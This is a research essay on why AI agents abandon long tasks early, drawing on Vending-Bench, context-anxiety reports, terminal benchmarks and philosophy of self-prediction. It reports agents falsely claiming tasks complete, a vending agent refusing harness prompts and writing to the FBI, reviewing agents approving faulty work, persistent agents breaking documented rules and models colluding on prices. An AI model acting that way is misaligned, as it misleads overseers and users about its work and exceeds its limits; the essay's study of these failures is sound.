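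In Hathidara's household experiment, the model became more pessimistic without failing more often. Its average forecast of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the type of training, while its success rate stayed at about 20%. This is only weak evidence against fatalism, because the training also rewarded success, and the model may not have been able to see its earlier forecasts when it chose what to do next.

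### Could pessimism explain early stopping?

General pessimism is unlikely to be the usual reason agents stop early, since nearly all the models in these studies overrated themselves. An agent could still become too pessimistic during a particular run. If it acted on forecasts like those Claude Opus 4.5 made three-quarters of the way through its runs, it might abandon many runs that would have succeeded. A model can also be too pessimistic about something narrower, such as how much context it has left.

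An agent that stops because it expects a run to fail usually has weak evidence for that. With a within-task AUROC of 0.55, it would rate a failing run as worse than a successful one only 55 times in 100. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. But some failures are much easier to foresee. An agent that has no permission to contact the bank's server can tell from that alone that it can't pass the tests that depend on the server.

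Overconfidence doesn't protect an agent from the lazy argument, because expecting success can make effort seem as pointless as expecting failure does. A more ordinary danger is that the agent may overestimate its progress, as the household agents did, and stop because it thinks it has finished. That would be a mistaken forecast rather than a fatalist inference. It fits the finding by Zheng and colleagues that agents that stopped early usually claimed the work was complete.

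## Do AI agents stop working on tasks they could have finished?

AI agents sometimes stop working on tasks they could have finished. Usually the agent seems to think it has already finished, or it has a fact wrong that makes more work look useless. Cases where an agent announces that it is giving up seem to be rarer, but they look more like the lazy argument.

### A simulated vending machine

The best-known case of an agent giving up comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. The test is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

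Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers with a search engine, order goods by email, and tell a second program, which stood in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

None of these jobs is hard, so the test mostly measured whether an agent could keep doing them for months of simulated time. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored each run by the agent's final net worth, meaning its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. They also had one person play for five hours.

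| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one. On average, every model stopped making sales before its run ended.

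The models also used their tools less as the simulated days went by, especially after about day 120. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the drop in the two best models to fewer runs still going by then. But o3-mini spent long periods doing little except waiting for the next day, and its net worth fell at around day 150.

An agent can be passive without being discouraged. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee from GPT-4o mini's runs, its sales didn't rise. Without the fee, it seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

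### How one agent closed its business

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It started to go wrong when the agent assumed that an order had arrived as soon as the delivery date in the supplier's email came. That morning the agent told the second program to restock the machine, but the goods weren't due until later in the day, so the program reported errors. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later. Most of the other failed runs went wrong in the same way.

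The agent also mistakenly thought the business would fail after ten days without a sale, when the real condition was failing to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. It searched the web for emergency contacts and wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, warning of imminent collapse. About fifty messages later, it announced that the business was closing because it had less than 24 hours left. It still had at least $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

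Up to this point, the agent had made mistaken forecasts. It thought the machine was broken because it believed the goods had arrived, and it expected the business to end within a day because it had misremembered the rule. Its appeals for help are evidence against fatalism, since asking for help makes sense only if help could change the outcome. Closing was also a bad decision, because a single sale would have saved the business even under the agent's version of the rule.

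The agent's later behaviour is harder to classify. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, which was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent interpreted the charges as theft and wrote to the FBI. Whenever it replied without using a tool, the harness told it to continue its mission, and it refused, saying that "The business is dead" and no mission could continue. It later declared the business "metaphysically impossible", and the last of the run's 1,076 messages was blank.

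By then the agent was treating success as impossible whether or not it acted, as a fatalist might. But it did so because it falsely believed the business no longer existed, not because it thought the future was settled. If the business had been gone, the agent could not have run it however hard it tried. Its error was still a mistaken forecast, though an extreme one.

The agent may also no longer have been forecasting anything. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, which must have included many of its own messages about the closure. Another such message may have been the most likely next text, much as a model's earlier errors can lead it to make more. The published excerpts aren't enough to tell, because a model's stated reasons may not be what caused it to stop.

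Other models responded differently to the same kind of mistake:

- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.
- The worst o3-mini run spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools without actually calling them. It sold nothing in that time, but it never decided to stop.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku went to the opposite extreme. It emailed a supplier every day with growing legal threats over goods that the supplier had in fact sent.

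The most useful case is a run by Gemini 2.0 Flash, because it shows what an agent could still do after giving up. At message 245, the agent wrote that its business had failed and that it could not continue. The harness kept prompting it to continue. More than 800 messages later, after it had started narrating its despair as a story, the agent worked out from the date on an email that its goods had been delivered after it tried to restock. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales. If the harness had ended the run when the agent first declared failure, the agent would never have discovered its mistake.

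### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length could not fully explain the breakdowns. An agent that runs for months has far more history than fits in its context window, so they tested whether a full window was the cause. For each of nine models, they compared the average day on which its memory filled up with the average day on which its sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167.

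The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and didn't fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. That doesn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns, either. A model that writes less each day will fill its memory later and get through more days before its messages run out, so the two figures could rise together for that reason alone.

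The timing of the breakdowns is better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory would have filled. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini agents did worse with larger memories than with smaller ones. So the breakdowns didn't coincide with the context window filling up, though forgetting may still have contributed to some.

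### Do current models still close the business?

Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, has since released a harder version called Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each model now runs the business for a full simulated year and must handle dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the average final bank balance over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and Epoch AI says even the best models earn a small fraction of that.

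Newer models can at least keep a business going. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a variant in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, which makes it very unlikely that it usually shut down in the third week, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in its shortest run. The agents could email one another and began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum it had proposed.

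These results don't rule out an occasional collapse. A good average can include a bad run, and a low final balance doesn't show whether an agent stopped trading or worked all year but paid too much for its stock. It isn't clear whether any current model still closes its business as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

### Context anxiety

Context anxiety, in which an agent wraps up a task early near an apparent context limit, has a clearer cause than the vending-machine breakdowns, because engineers found a way to stop the behavior.

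*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that researchers at the coding company Cognition had noticed Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarising its work and making quicker decisions as it approached its token limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of tokens left. It also consistently underestimated how many remained, though its estimates were very precise.

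Suppose the coding agent needs 50,000 more tokens to fix its nine failing tests. It has 80,000 left but estimates that it has only 30,000, so it stops and writes a summary to avoid being cut off halfway through a repair. That would be sensible if the estimate were correct, but the agent could have fixed all nine tests with 30,000 tokens to spare.

Cognition worked around this by switching on a mode with a million-token window while limiting actual use to 200,000 tokens. According to Nolan, the model then appeared to have plenty of room and went back to working normally. Since it still couldn't use more than 200,000 tokens, this is strong evidence that the apparent shortage of space was driving the behaviour.

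It is slightly weaker evidence that the model was reasoning from a forecast. Training might have taught the model to wrap up whenever little space seemed to remain, and the workaround would have stopped that habit too. Fatalism is the least likely explanation, because the model rushed to finish something while it still could.

Compacting the agent's history wasn't enough to fix the problem. Anthropic explains that the same agent carries on with a shortened history, so its anxiety can persist. Its engineers used context resets instead. The harness cleared the context window and started a new agent, which read a handover describing the state of the work and the next steps. This solved the problem, but it made the harness more complicated and each run slower and more expensive.

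A fresh agent can also stop early because it wrongly concludes that the whole project is finished. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier work on such harnesses, describes agents that did this after starting a new session and seeing how much their predecessors had built. Anthropic's engineers had another agent list the project's tasks at the start, and later agents worked through the list one feature at a time. Such a list should make it easier for an agent to see what is still missing.

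When Anthropic's engineers moved to Claude Opus 4.5, they found they could drop the resets and run a whole project as one session. The earlier post described the anxiety as largely removed, but Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour "was gone" and that the resets had become "dead weight". Neither post measures how often either model stopped early, so these are engineers' impressions of their own company's products. Still, the engineers removed the resets they had built to deal with the problem, which they would be unlikely to have done if it had still been serious.

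The later models still handed in unfinished work. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours on a music-production program. A separate agent then inspected the program and found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The inspecting agents were also unreliable at first. An engineer at Anthropic watched them find real faults, convince themselves that the faults didn't matter, and approve the work.

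### How failed runs end

To learn how common early stopping is, researchers need to record how large numbers of runs end, since stories about single runs can't show this. They also need to separate endings that look alike from outside. An agent may choose to stop because it has given up or because it thinks it has finished. It may also repeat itself until it reaches a limit, or run out of time while making progress.

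*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* has one of the clearest breakdowns of failed runs, covering 660 of them. Its 46 tasks include repairing scientific software, reproducing published experiments and playing long games, and agents had 90 minutes for each. An automatic grader gave partial credit from 0 to 1, and a run needed at least 0.95 to pass.

| How the run ended | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
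| The 90 minutes ran out | 518 | 79% |
| The agent stopped with a score below 0.75 | 110 | 17% |
| The agent stopped with a score of 0.75 or more | 14 | 2% |
| The harness failed | 18 | 3% |

The agent chose to stop in 124 of these runs, or 19%. The true share could be slightly different, because the published totals imply 732 failures (782 runs minus 50 passes), which leaves 72 unaccounted for. Even so, far more runs ended because the agent ran out of time. Most of those agents weren't close to finishing, and their average score was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model.

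The 14 high-scoring stops look like false claims of completion. Seven different models stopped on the same legal task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They probably stopped because the work looked finished and they could see no sign of the hidden checks they were failing. It is unlikely that all seven lost hope at the same point.

The other 110 stops are harder to interpret because the benchmark doesn't separate agents that gave up from agents that wrongly thought they had finished. Kimi K2.6 had an average score of only 0.11 when it stopped, and the paper describes it as abandoning tasks. But an agent can also score 0.11 if it misunderstands a task and thinks it has finished. So at most 17% of the failures in the table ended with an agent giving up, unless some of the agents that ran out of time had already stopped trying.

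An earlier benchmark called HORIZON sorts failures by cause instead of by how the run ended. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed. The tasks involved using websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. For the websites and operating systems, they took short tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed and added steps or joined several together, so an agent that failed one of these longer tasks could usually do the parts it was built from.

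A language model assigned each failure to one of seven categories, such as planning errors and memory limitations. Planning errors were the most common, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. No category is for giving up, so the figures don't measure how often agents stopped by choice. Stopping too soon can count as a planning error if the agent skips steps, as a false assumption if it loses track of the task, or as an instruction error if it concludes too early that it has succeeded.

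The categories are also somewhat uncertain. Two human experts who labelled the same 40 failures had an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The language model did well against one human, scoring 0.84, but that check covered only 40 cases, which is small compared with nearly 2,000 failures.

In some runs, different endings could easily be confused. In one, an agent had to report the total of a cancelled order on a shopping site. It found the total, $365.42, but kept going back to the video-games page until it reached the 60-step limit. The log records this as "Early stop: Reach max steps 60". Anyone counting early stops by searching for "Early stop" would include this run, although the agent was stuck in a loop and never chose to stop.

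In another run, an agent saved a list of files to a text file. The command printed nothing on the screen, as it should, but the agent took this to mean that there were no files and gave 0 as its final answer. It stopped early because it thought it was done. Other agents switched partway through to an unrelated question about a system folder and answered that instead. They hadn't given up either, but they had lost track of their original task.

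The robot tasks show that success rates can fall sharply on longer tasks even when agents can't stop early. The model wrote a complete plan in advance and a simulator carried it out, so the model saw no early results that could have led it to give up. GPT-5-mini's success rate still fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 7% on the longest. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the failures in this group were planning errors. A sharp fall in success on long tasks is therefore not enough to show that agents are giving up.

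### When the harness won't accept a false finish

One way to find out whether an agent stopped too soon is to make it keep working. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* with 15 recent models on 77 tasks, and extended the time limit to three hours. Whenever an agent claimed to have completed a task, the harness checked the work and continued the run if the work failed.

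Many claims of completion were premature. GPT-6 Astra, which solved more tasks than any other model, typically first claimed to be finished after 7 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol after 8. In runs where they never solved the task, GPT-6 Astra claimed completion an average of 24 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 17 times and MiniMax M3 58 times. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were among the more cautious models, often waiting at least an hour and a half before their first claim.

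Across all models, 92% of the claims came from runs that never passed. This figure sounds worse than it is, because a run can end with its first correct claim but can keep making false ones for three hours. If the roughly 17% of runs that passed had made one claim each, the rest would have needed to average only about 2.4 claims to produce the 92% figure.

Some repeated claims may also be insincere. Once an agent has learned that the harness checks its work and lets it continue, it could make a claim as an easy way to test its latest attempt. The first claim is better evidence of misjudgment, since the agent has not yet seen what happens when it is wrong.

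Sending agents back to work seems to have helped. GPT-6 Astra typically took 24 minutes on the tasks it solved, compared with 7 minutes across all its tasks to first claim that it had finished. These figures cover different sets of runs, but the gap suggests that some of its first claims were premature and that it went on to solve those tasks. An ordinary harness would have accepted those claims, and the tasks would have counted as failures.

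Overall, 42% of solutions came after the first hour. In the runs that never succeeded on the original type of task, every model's average score was higher after three hours than after one. Many of these agents had made several false claims by then, and their scores should have levelled off if each rejected claim had convinced them that failure was inevitable. These averages don't rule out discouragement in individual runs, and the harness gave the agents little choice about continuing.

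Continuing wasn't always worthwhile. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly because agents playing games or solving puzzles damaged their earlier work. Li and colleagues also estimate that a solution found in the third hour cost about $708, compared with $90 for one found in the first. These estimates exaggerate the difference somewhat because they leave out discounts for text the model has already processed. Even so, an agent that could have finished a task for another $700 may have been right to stop.

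The new benchmark records how often agents claim to have finished, but not how often they want to stop because they expect to fail. If an agent can end a run only by declaring the task complete, one that expects to fail has to make the same declaration as one that thinks it has succeeded. Researchers could distinguish the two by letting agents also stop by reporting that they cannot finish the task and why. The harness could then send some of those agents back to work to see how many were wrong about being unable to finish.

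## What makes agents stop early?

An agent may stop with work left to do because it expects to fail. It may also stop because its training taught it to finish at about that point, because its harness makes stopping too easy, or because it misread how much work the user wants. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one of them and see whether the agent still stops.

### Training on shortened records

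*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* varied how much of a long job each agent saw in training. Every agent started as the same small model, Qwen3-8B, and learned by imitating the same 59,407 records of a stronger model completing tasks in a terminal. The 4K agent learned from only the first 4,096 tokens of the stronger model's output in each record, while the 8K, 12K and 16K agents learned from the first 8,192, 12,288 and 16,384. These limits applied to the training material, not to how long the agents could work afterwards.

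The study describes the 4K agent as stopping prematurely, the 12K agent as persisting productively, and the 16K agent as over-persistent, meaning it often continued when it should have stopped. Each agent attempted every task eight times.

| Successful attempts | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing an old Fortran build (of 8) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Recovering an archive's password (of 8) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
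| Git workflow task (of 8) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Simple web scraper (of 8) | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Task in the Vim text editor (of 8) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| All tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |

The Fortran build always fails at first, so an agent can succeed only if it keeps going after a failure. The 16K agent was by far the best at this. On the web scraper, the same agent often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then got stuck trying to fix it or broke the program.

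The results don't fit the labels neatly. The 8K agent did best on the scraper and the Vim task, but the 4K agent's runs on the Vim task were the longest of all, averaging 28 rounds compared with 13 for the 8K agent. Differences of one or two successes in eight could also be due to chance.

A stopping habit would explain the 4K agent's behaviour even if the agent made no forecast. Every ending it saw in training came from a short job, and it never saw what the stronger model did deep into a long one. But the longer records also taught agents how to recover. The 16K agent had 83 successes that followed an error, compared with 61 for the 4K agent. An agent that can't repair its mistakes has less to gain by continuing, so some of the 4K agent's stops may have been justified. It also made ordinary misjudgements, such as sometimes seeing the bug in the scraper and dismissing it as acceptable.

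*Back to Basics* (2026) tests habit more cleanly. Its researchers trained a web-browsing agent on short exercises in one or two basic skills each. On full tasks from the WebArena-Lite benchmark, the agent's median run then fell from 40 actions, the maximum allowed, to 8. When the researchers repeated the training without the final "done" step of each exercise, the agent used all 40 actions in 96% of its runs. Removing those steps gave the agent no information about its chances of success, so a forecast of those chances doesn't easily explain the change.

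The habit didn't cause the agent's failures, though. On another set of tasks, it succeeded 39.2% of the time with the "done" steps and 34.4% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent had learned the separate skills but couldn't combine them to complete a whole task, and more time didn't help.

### Taking away the option to stop

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each. Their basic agent could end its run at any time. They also built an "iterative" agent that had to work until its time ran out. A perfect replication would score 100%.

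| Model | Could end early | Could not end early |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The two OpenAI models did much better when they couldn't stop. But the iterative agent also used different prompts, which told the model at each step to take only the next step towards replicating the paper. Claude was the only model that hadn't often finished early, so it had little to gain from losing the option to stop, and the new prompts probably made it do worse. The prompts may therefore also account for part of the other models' gains. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude would have beaten o1 if they had removed the option to stop but kept the basic prompts.

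The extra work improved only the code-writing score. o1's score on the requirements for writing code rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, but its score on running that code successfully fell from 5.7% to 4.5%, and neither version reproduced any of the papers' results. o1 had been stopping too soon, but it also ran out of useful work long before the time limit. Giving it 36 hours instead of 12 raised its overall score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

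These models are old, but harnesses still make a large difference. In *SkillHorizon*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18% of 50 finance tasks in one harness and 84% in a Codex setup. This shows that a model can fail most of a set of long tasks even when it has the ability to do them, though the comparison doesn't isolate the handling of early stops.

### Telling the agent to keep going

Starace and colleagues found that the instruction to take only the next step made models much less likely to finish early, even when the models could still choose to stop. The instruction gives no information about the chance of success, so it should have made little difference to an agent that had stopped because it thought more work was useless. It makes more sense as a fix for a different problem seen in early trials, where reasoning models such as o1 tended to try to finish the whole task in a single response.

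Researchers rarely test an instruction to persist on its own. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures whether persistent agents break rules, compares agents with and without "persistence", but its persistent agents differ from the others in three ways:

- The harness keeps its standard instructions about completing tasks, which the other agents don't get.
- The user's message ends with a sentence telling the agent to see the task through.
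- Whenever an agent quits with work left to do, the harness sends it back, up to six times.

Any difference in how long the agents work could come from the wording, from being sent back, or from both. Measuring the effect of the wording would require adding the sentence and changing nothing else.

Persistence can also do harm. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* that persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% on tasks that agents couldn't finish without breaking a documented rule.

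### Did GPT-4 take a winter break?

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, they had to break their requests into smaller pieces to get a task done. One popular explanation, the "winter break hypothesis", was that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December, and did less itself when the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation gave a December date. In that case, the model would be copying a human habit rather than acting on a forecast.

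Rob Lynch, whom CIO Dive identifies as head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested whether the date affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. He gave it the same programming task many times, with a May date in half of the runs and a December date in the other half. According to his results, quoted in Willison (2023), the answers averaged 4,298 in length with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, about 5% less. With 477 answers in each group, a t-test gave a p-value below 0.0000003.

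Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the t-test assumes a normal distribution, which the lengths of the answers didn't have. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he found no significant difference with a more suitable test. But a t-test is usually reliable with groups this large even when the data aren't normally distributed, so his objection isn't decisive by itself. Other people also had trouble reproducing the result, as CIO Dive reported, and that matters more.

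A comparison of two dates also can't show that the season matters, because almost any change of date changes a model's answers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. On mathematics problems, one model's accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between its best and worst dates. They looked for patterns on multiple-choice questions and found no consistent trend in accuracy over the year. A date that helped one model was about as likely to hurt another as to help it.

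Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that replacing one plausible date with another changed the length of an answer by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Some answers grew and others shrank, so the average length across all answers may have changed less. Still, Lynch would have needed to test several dates from each season to show that December was special.

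Neither study tested the version of GPT-4 that people complained about, so they don't rule the hypothesis out. Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* that OpenAI's chief executive had announced an improvement in February 2024, which suggests that the company had corrected a fault. Even if Lynch's result was real, making an answer 5% shorter is very different from abandoning a task.

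### Learned helplessness

The lazy argument has a counterpart in animal psychology. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes the classic experiment, in which pairs of dogs received electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end a shock by pressing a panel with its head. The other received the same shocks, but its panel did nothing. A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the dogs whose panels had done nothing never learned to escape.

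Martin Seligman and Steven Maier called this learned helplessness. They thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, which is close to the conclusion of the lazy argument. They later argued instead that passivity is the default response to shocks an animal can't control, and that the dogs with a working panel had learned to overcome it.

In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) borrows the idea to describe a chatbot. In one 86-turn conversation, the model readily analysed other companies and institutions but repeatedly declined similar requests about its own provider. It said, for example, that the function wasn't available or that it would need internal documents. Lee calls this "learned incapacity" and links it to training on human feedback, which teaches a model to give responses that people rate highly.

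One conversation can't show how common the pattern is or what causes it, and Lee doesn't claim otherwise. Lee offers a formula in which the model tends to refuse when "alignment pressure" exceeds its "competence", but infers both quantities from the same conversation the formula is supposed to describe, so that conversation can't test the formula.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that nothing the helpless dogs did affected the shocks. Training on human feedback rewards some responses and penalises others, so a model that learns to decline certain questions does so because its responses affect its rewards. The dogs also stayed passive in a new situation where they could have escaped, whereas Lee's chatbot worked normally on other subjects. An ordinary policy of avoiding sensitive topics would explain the chatbot's behaviour, but it would not make an agent abandon a long coding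 job.

Schulz ran a much closer equivalent of the dog experiment on identical copies of a small language model. In each pair, one copy earned rewards for giving a particular sequence of answers in a simple game. The other received the same rewards at the same times whatever it answered, so it had no control over them. Both then learned a new task. The copies with control learned it faster in all eight pairs, but copies that had received no rewards at all learned about as fast as the copies without control. The difference therefore came mostly from the benefit of having control rather than from harm done by lacking it, as the revised account of the dogs would predict.

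The copies without control did become passive in one respect. Schulz had attached a small penalty to one of the answers, to represent the effort of pressing a panel, and these copies learned to avoid that answer. This was sensible, since accepting the penalty gained them nothing. The experiment measured how fast a model learns from further training, not whether an agent gives up partway through a task.

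Research on other kinds of agents adds little to our understanding of why agents stop early. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) reviews a study that used the term "learned helplessness" for agents that stopped acting when trapped among punishing outcomes. The study compared them with agents of other designs, but it needed to compare them with identical agents trained without the trap. Small language-model agents often keep acting instead of becoming passive. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that after a tool call fails, they become more likely to repeat it, even if their instructions tell them not to.

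### Which stops does a forecast explain?

A forecast best explains early stopping when the agent changes its behaviour after learning something new about the task. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients in long cases. Most unfinished runs ended because the agent stopped, and the agents often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't. When the researchers gave the agents a verified route through each case, Gemini Flash's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and Muse Spark's rose from 44.0% to 97.2%.

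These agents seem to have stopped because they didn't know what was left to do, which is a mistaken forecast. Knowing the route shouldn't have helped so much if they just had a habit of stopping after a certain amount of work. Setbacks don't seem to have discouraged them, since removing the friction the researchers had built into the cases didn't raise the pass rate. Context anxiety also fits a forecast, since it went away when the model appeared to have more room.

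*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) gives some evidence that agents stop when they have run out of ideas. It studied agents that looked for ways to exploit software flaws, in a harness that kept them going after they tried to stop. Once an agent had tried to stop several times in quick succession, it almost never made further progress before the harness next condensed its history. The agent may have judged its prospects correctly, or it may have been continuing the pattern of repeated attempts to stop that was by then in its context window.

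Other findings fit poorly with the idea that agents stop because they expect to fail, since such agents should be more likely to stop the longer they go without improving their score. On AutoLab, Zheng and colleagues found that each doubling of the time since the last improvement cut the odds of stopping by about 40%. Once they allowed for the agents' tendency to stop just after handing in work, the time since the last improvement made no difference to those odds.

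Models also differed in how long they worked on the same tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after using 21% of their time, while GLM-5.2 typically used all of it. Training could easily produce that difference, and differences in forecasts could too. But nobody has shown that GPT-5.5 is the more pessimistic model, and agents in general are overconfident.

Agents also often continue despite signs that they will fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) could predict failure from a model's internal activity after the first round of a task. That activity may mostly reflect how hard the task is, and it doesn't reliably make the agent stop.

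The forecasts that fit the evidence are about how much work remains or how much room is left, and neither kind is a sign of fatalist reasoning.

### Can an agent's reasons be trusted?

The cause is hard to find partly because agents can't be relied on to explain why they stopped. In PaperBench, they usually said they had been told to replicate only part of the paper, when the task was to replicate all of it. Some said they had met a problem they couldn't solve. Taken at face value, the first explanation is a misunderstanding and the second is a forecast of failure, but either could be an excuse the model produced because it was already about to stop.

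The experiments with dates show how a model's written reasoning can leave out a cause of its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked one model to reason step by step before answering questions unrelated to the date. They expected this to reduce the date's effect, but the effect grew. The date changed the first few words of the reasoning, which led to different arguments and answers. Someone who read only the reasoning would have no reason to suspect the date. Similarly, an agent's written reasons for stopping might cause it to stop, even if they leave out what prompted them.

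An agent's stated reason for stopping is more believable if changing the thing it mentions also changes what the agent does, as changing the apparent space did with context anxiety. Similarly, if an agent says it was asked for only part of a job, but stops at the same point after being told plainly that the whole job is required, its explanation was probably wrong.

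## When should an agent stop because it expects to fail?

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before an important job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes it, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate can write the review, but she knows that if she agrees, she will put it off until it is too late. Should she agree?

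The philosopher Holly Smith published the original version of this case in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the debate around it. Actualists say Procrastinate should decline because of what she would do if she agreed, while possibilists say she should agree because agreeing is part of the best thing she could do.

An AI planner reasons like an actualist if it won't begin a fifty-step repair because it expects to quit at step thirty. Both the planner and Professor Procrastinate accept that the work would succeed if they did it, so neither is making a fatalist inference. The crowding-out thesis doesn't apply to their forecasts, because they are forecasting later choices.

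### Planning around your own failings

The main argument for declining is that agreeing leads to the worst result. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar case, in which someone who is afraid of flying would do best to buy a plane ticket and take the trip, but if she bought the ticket, she wouldn't board the plane, wasting the money. It is hard to believe she should buy it anyway. A friend who knew Procrastinate well would also tell her to decline.

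Possibilists reply that Procrastinate ought to agree and write the review, but that if she isn't going to write it, she ought to decline. They add that the most useful advice can be false. If lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what you say, you should tell the child to turn left.

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) defends the actualist answer, which oddly implies that Procrastinate ought to say no and also ought to say yes and write the review, though she can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their explanation. She ought to say no only because she wouldn't write the review if she said yes. If she did say yes and write it, that reason would no longer hold, and she would have done everything she ought to do. Her reason for declining therefore depends on a failing she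 could overcome.

That also makes the reason suspicious. Procrastinate seems to treat her own future choice as though someone else will make it. *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* (White 2020) gives a starker example. A friend receives a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that he should save it, but says he is only making a prediction, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same.

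Berislav Marušić, whose work on resolutions Vavova drew on, thinks that this kind of prediction is always evasive. He argues that if something is up to you, you should decide it, and that predicting it from evidence treats it as though it were not up to you. White disagrees. Suppose you want to phone your mother on Mother's Day, but you usually end up saying something cruel to her. You can't settle now how you will speak to her, because you would probably abandon any resolution once she asked about your love life. You can admit this and still accept that a cruel remark would be your own fault. It may be responsible to send an email instead.

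But White doesn't think every predicted failure justifies settling for less. In another of his examples, a friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, while doing so will make him popular. Similarly, a dieter who expects to give up his diet soon decides he may as well have the pizza. A simple expected value calculation could support both choices, but Pierre and the dieter seem to be giving in to their failings rather than coping with them.

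White's explanation is an anti-opportunism constraint, under which you may not use a predicted failing to gain something you would have to give up if you could rely on yourself. The email protects your mother's feelings, as a kind phone call would, so you would care about this reason even if you trusted yourself. But Pierre's loyalty to his friend already outweighed his wish to be popular, and expecting to be disloyal later doesn't change that. By this test, Procrastinate may decline so that the student can find another reviewer, but not to give herself a free afternoon.

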